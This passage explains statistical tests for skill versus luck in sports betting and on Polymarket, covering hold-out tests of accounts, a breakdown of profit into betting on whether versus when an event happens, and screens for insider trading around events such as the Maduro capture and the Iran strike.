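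They then tested the rule on 31,074 later games, from September 2015 to February 2016, using odds available between one and five hours before the start. The rule returned 9.9% on 6,994 bets, 4.8 standard deviations above the random average. The random bets returned 0.2% on average, so taking the best of up to 32 prices was apparently enough on its own to cancel the bookmakers' margin in this period.

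An unusually high price is not always a mistake. In the ten-year simulation, the rule won 44.4% of its bets, while the consensus, corrected for the margin, implied 45.9%. Over so many bets, that gap is about seven standard deviations. The bookmakers with outlying odds may sometimes have known something the others did not, or some recorded prices may have been out of date. In the later games, the rule won slightly more often than the consensus implied.

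### A short run with real money

Kaunitz and colleagues checked the bookmakers' websites before recording each bet to find out whether the odds were available. About 30% of the odds shown on their own screen had already changed. They made 407 simulated bets this way, for a profit of $1,128.50, and then 265 real bets of $50 each, for a profit of $957.50.

Together, the 672 bets made $2,086. Random bets on games from a similar period lost $670 on average, with a standard deviation of $2,047. The actual result was 1.34 standard deviations above the random average, and a random strategy would do at least that well about one time in 11.

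This result is not significant at the 5% level, but the run was too short to be a fair test. If the rule's true advantage over random bets was 6.8 percentage points, as in the ten-year simulation, a run of 672 bets had only about a 23% chance of reaching significance. Raising that chance to 80% would have taken about 2,700 bets.

The p-value also depends on the reference strategy, which is imperfect. If the random bets had been placed at odds of about 2.30, their standard deviation would have been only about $1,480. With the same average loss, the p-value would then have been about 3% instead of 9%, although such bets would probably have lost less on average.

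A few months after Kaunitz and colleagues began betting real money, bookmakers started refusing their bets or accepting only small ones. One set a limit of $1.25 and another $10.45. Some also inspected bets by hand before accepting them. Because of these restrictions, Kaunitz and colleagues stopped betting, and they concluded that the market was "rigged" against successful customers.

Such limits reduce a bettor's profit and distort the test. If bookmakers reject the bets that look most generous, the accepted ones will do worse than the full strategy would have. The simulations are strong evidence that some odds were too high, but they don't show that a bettor could have kept betting at those odds.

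### Sorting 1.72 million Polymarket accounts

Polymarket's public trading records allow much larger tests. The London Business School and Yale study mentioned earlier is *Prediction Market Accuracy* (April 2026), by Roberto Gomez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung. It covers 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025.

As described earlier, the researchers replayed each account's trades 10,000 times, randomly reversing them event by event. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, by Maksym Nechepurenko, reports the results.

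| Group | Result of the test | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners | p-value below 5% | 3.14% |
| Lucky winners | Profit, but not significant | 29.0% |
| Unlucky losers | Loss, but not significant | 61.4% |
| Unskilled losers | p-value above 95% | 6.4% |
| Market makers | Classified separately, by how they trade | 0.1% |

The evidence is less definite than these names suggest. A "lucky winner" may have a real edge but too few bets to show it. According to The Jerusalem Post, about 60% of the lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events. About 68% of all accounts lost money, so the lucky winners may have done slightly better than average, although the two groups are not strictly comparable.

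The hold-out test is much better evidence of skill than the number of skilled winners, which is not evidence by itself. If 1.72 million accounts without skill each had a 5% chance of passing, about 86,000 would pass, more than the 54,477 that did. But many accounts traded too few events to have any chance of passing. If only 300,000 had a 5% chance, about 15,000 would pass by luck.

### At least 41% skilled?

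Gomez-Cram and colleagues classified accounts using one set of events, then tested them again on other events. Of the accounts that passed the first test, 44% also passed the second.

The earlier formula for estimating how many players are skilled also works for these selected accounts. If accounts without skill pass the second test 5% of the time, the estimate is lowest when skilled accounts always pass:

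(0.44 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 41%.

At least 41% of the selected accounts would therefore be skilled. If skilled accounts pass only 80% of the time, the share rises to 52%.

Applying the 41% minimum to all 54,477 skilled winners gives about 22,000 accounts, or 1.3% of all accounts. Gomez-Cram states in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that about 3% of accounts "earn profits persistently". That figure includes accounts that passed the test by luck.

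The Jerusalem Post reports that only about 10% of mutual funds stayed in the skilled group in a similar test. A Polymarket trader who bets on hundreds of events is more likely to pass twice than an equally skilled fund manager whose returns provide fewer independent results, so the lower rate for funds doesn't necessarily mean that skill is rarer among their managers.

#### When accounts without skill pass too often

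The 41% minimum depends on the assumption that only 5% of unskilled accounts pass the second test. That rate could be higher if the outcomes of events are linked, because the study assigned events at random to two sets that covered the same period. For example, someone who bet on Republicans in many contests in 2024 might pass both tests because of a single swing in the vote.

In Jia and Sun's simulations, fewer than 1% of the accounts that passed their test were false positives when the test allowed for links between events. When the test ignored those links, between 12.5% and 39.4% were false positives.

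A second problem is that reversing trades at random can make an uninformed trader who habitually buys favourites look skilled, as the example of the 95-cent contracts showed. An account that buys one correctly priced contract at 90 cents on each of ten events passes the test 35% of the time. With 20 events, it passes about 12% of the time.

Such accounts are also more likely to pass the first test, so they make up a larger share of the selected accounts than of all accounts. The table shows how the minimum changes if unskilled accounts pass the second test more often.

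| Unskilled accounts that pass the second test | Minimum share with skill |
|---|---|
| 5% | 41% |
| 12% | 36% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 35% | 14% |
| 44% | 0% |

Some traders persistently favour contracts priced at 90 cents or more. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe ranked accounts by how strongly they had favoured these contracts. The top tenth made 15.1% of all such purchases in the following month but earned less on them than other buyers did, so the habit was not a sign of superior information.

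Many accounts with good records tend to buy favourites. Jia and Sun selected accounts partly for their high win rates, then grouped them by the prices they paid. Of the 587 accounts they could classify, 252 were in a group whose members typically made nearly half their purchases at 90 cents or more.

The best check would be to repeat the hold-out test with outcomes drawn from the prices, because buying correctly priced favourites would not help an account pass that version. Gomez-Cram and colleagues also found that the skilled accounts' trades predicted the next change in price, which a habit of buying favourites would not easily explain.

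#### Other evidence of persistence

InGame reports the excess hit rate, which does allow for favourites. It is the average payout of a trader's contracts minus their average price. For the top 2% of Polymarket traders it was between 8 and 15 cents per contract, and InGame concludes that these traders were not just lucky.

But if the traders were ranked by the same results, luck alone could produce figures like these. If many traders without skill each bought 100 independent contracts at 50 cents, the top 2% would have an average excess hit rate of about 12 cents. The measure is convincing only if it comes from trades that were not used to rank the traders.

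Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that traders' monthly performance was modestly persistent, but warned that this may reflect sample selection instead of skill.

Jia and Sun used accounts' recent results and trading activity to predict whether they would make a profit the following week. Their predictions had an 8.6% lower Brier score than ones that gave every account the same chance. But when they left out accounts with neither a profit nor a loss in the previous week, the best improvement was less than 1%. Much of the apparent persistence came from accounts that had been inactive.

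### What kind of skill?

Nechepurenko mainly criticizes the Polymarket test for combining very different kinds of skill. Sports and politics each account for about 35% of trading, and cryptocurrency for 19%. The test cannot show whether a skilled winner reacts quickly to basketball injuries, follows large cryptocurrency transfers, uses good weather models or has secret military information.

Testing each topic separately would help but reduce statistical power. An account that traded 15 events might have bet on only two in geopolitics, and two events can never give a p-value below 25%. The researchers have also not released their code or their classifications of individual accounts. Others could repeat the work from the public trading records but cannot check the existing labels directly.

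#### Knowing whether and knowing when

*Whether Is Not When* separates skill at predicting whether a geopolitical event will happen from skill at predicting when. Traders can profit from either in Polymarket's geopolitical markets, which often list the same question with several deadlines.

Let p be the price of the contract the trader buys and π the price of the contract with the latest deadline. The ratio G = p/π is then the probability that the event happens by the earlier deadline if it happens at all. Let y be 1 if the trader's contract pays out and 0 if it does not, and let Y be the same for the latest contract. The profit on one contract is

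y − p = G × (Y − π) + Y × (y − G).

The first term is the profit from betting on whether, and the second is the profit from betting on when.

On February 21, 2026, a contract on a US strike on Iran by February 28 cost 20 cents, and one on a strike by December 31 cost 75 cents, so G was 0.20/0.75, or about 27%. The strike came on February 28, and a buyer of the first contract made 80 cents. About 7 cents of this came from betting that a strike would happen, and 73 cents from betting that it would happen so soon.

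The study tested each part of the profit by reversing trades at random. For betting on whether events would happen, 5.0% of 71,133 accounts passed at the 5% level, about as many as luck alone would produce. The evidence of skill in timing was stronger. Among accounts that had traded on at least ten questions, 12.7% passed the timing test, and the estimated share with true skill was 7% to 11%.

The hold-out test was stricter than the test for Polymarket as a whole because it used earlier questions to select accounts and later ones to test them.

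| Profit tested | Selected accounts that passed again | Other accounts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the event happens | 12.7% | 6.4% |
| When it happens | 22.5% | 9.0% |

The unselected accounts also passed more than 5% of the time. Some of them may have had skill that the first test did not detect, or the test may pass unskilled accounts too often. If the last column gives the pass rate for unskilled accounts, then at least 7% of the accounts selected for betting on whether an event would happen were skilled, as were at least 15% of those selected for timing. These minimums are far below 41%, but skilled accounts could easily fail the second test because the questions were all geopolitical and many accounts had traded on only a few of them.

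#### Profit from how people trade

Some profitable traders may know no more about events than anyone else. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders tended to post offers and wait for others to accept them, while unsuccessful traders tended to accept existing offers. In *Whether Is Not When*, the accounts with significant timing profits also favored posting offers, doing so in 62% of their trading by volume, compared with 36% for other accounts.

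Suppose a trader repeatedly buys a contract at 49 cents and sells it at 51, making two cents each time regardless of how the event turns out. Reversing the trades turns every gain into a loss, so after enough events the trader will pass the direction test. The trader has a real skill, but it is getting good prices rather than forecasting.

### Insiders who bet only once

The direction test cannot detect someone who uses secret information on a single event. One event has only two possible directions, so a winning account has a p-value of 50%, however large its profit.

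For example, three accounts that bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, made about $626,000 when US forces captured him on January 3, 2026. Gomez-Cram and colleagues' test classified them as lucky winners. In April, US prosecutors charged an army master sergeant with using classified information about the operation to make about $409,881 on Polymarket. One of the three accounts had made $409,882. Nechepurenko notes the match but does not claim to have proved that the account was the sergeant's.

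That account had traded about $34,000. If it bought all its contracts and held them until they paid out, they cost about eight cents each on average. Even a test based on prices would then give a p-value of about 8% for this one event. The case for inside information depends much more on who was betting and what that person knew than on that p-value.

Gomez-Cram and colleagues used a separate rule to find one-off insiders. They flagged accounts that opened in the seven days before an event, traded only on that event, traded at least $1,000, made a profit of at least $1,000, and then stopped trading. The 1,950 flagged accounts had a median profit of $2,758. Nechepurenko notes that these could include new users who made one lucky bet on a famous event, or traders who open a new account for each event to protect their privacy.

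The flagged accounts' trades also predicted the outcomes of events, but this is weak evidence of inside information because the rule includes only accounts that made money. If 2,000 new users each bet $1,000 at even odds and then left, about 1,000 would double their money and meet the rule. A fairer test would also include accounts that behaved the same way and lost.

### A screen for informed trading

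Mitts and Ofir (2026) searched for suspicious bets by account and market. They examined more than 210,000 pairs, each consisting of one account's trading in one market, from 2023 to early 2026. According to Nechepurenko's summary, their score combines five features:

- the size of the bet compared with other traders' bets
- its size compared with the account's usual bets
- its profit
- how close it came to the event
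- how far the account's trades were all in one direction.

Mitts and Ofir estimate that the suspicious trades made about $143 million in total.

A high score is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the trader had inside information. Someone might make a large, late bet after reading public news more carefully than others. Luck can also raise the score, because profit is part of it. Of 1,000 uninformed traders who each make a large, late bet at a correct price of ten cents, about 100 will win nine times their stake.

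Mitts and Ofir give the example of six new accounts that reportedly made about $1.2 million from bets placed in the hours before the US strike on Iran, mostly on the contract for a strike by February 28. A day before the strike, that contract was priced at seven cents, according to *Whether Is Not When*. The timing is suspicious, but all six accounts won because of the same event, so their success is barely stronger statistical evidence than one account's would be.

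Other traders had been just as confident about the wrong date. On January 14, the contract for a strike by January 31 reached 78 cents, but it paid nothing. A search for suspicious profits would miss the people who lost money on it.

*Whether Is Not When* also tested whether unusual buying gave advance warning of geopolitical events. It measured net buying over the previous 24 hours by new accounts, the largest accounts and accounts with significant timing profits. None of these measures meaningfully improved on current prices in predicting whether an event would happen within the next one or three days. A few insiders could still have been active.
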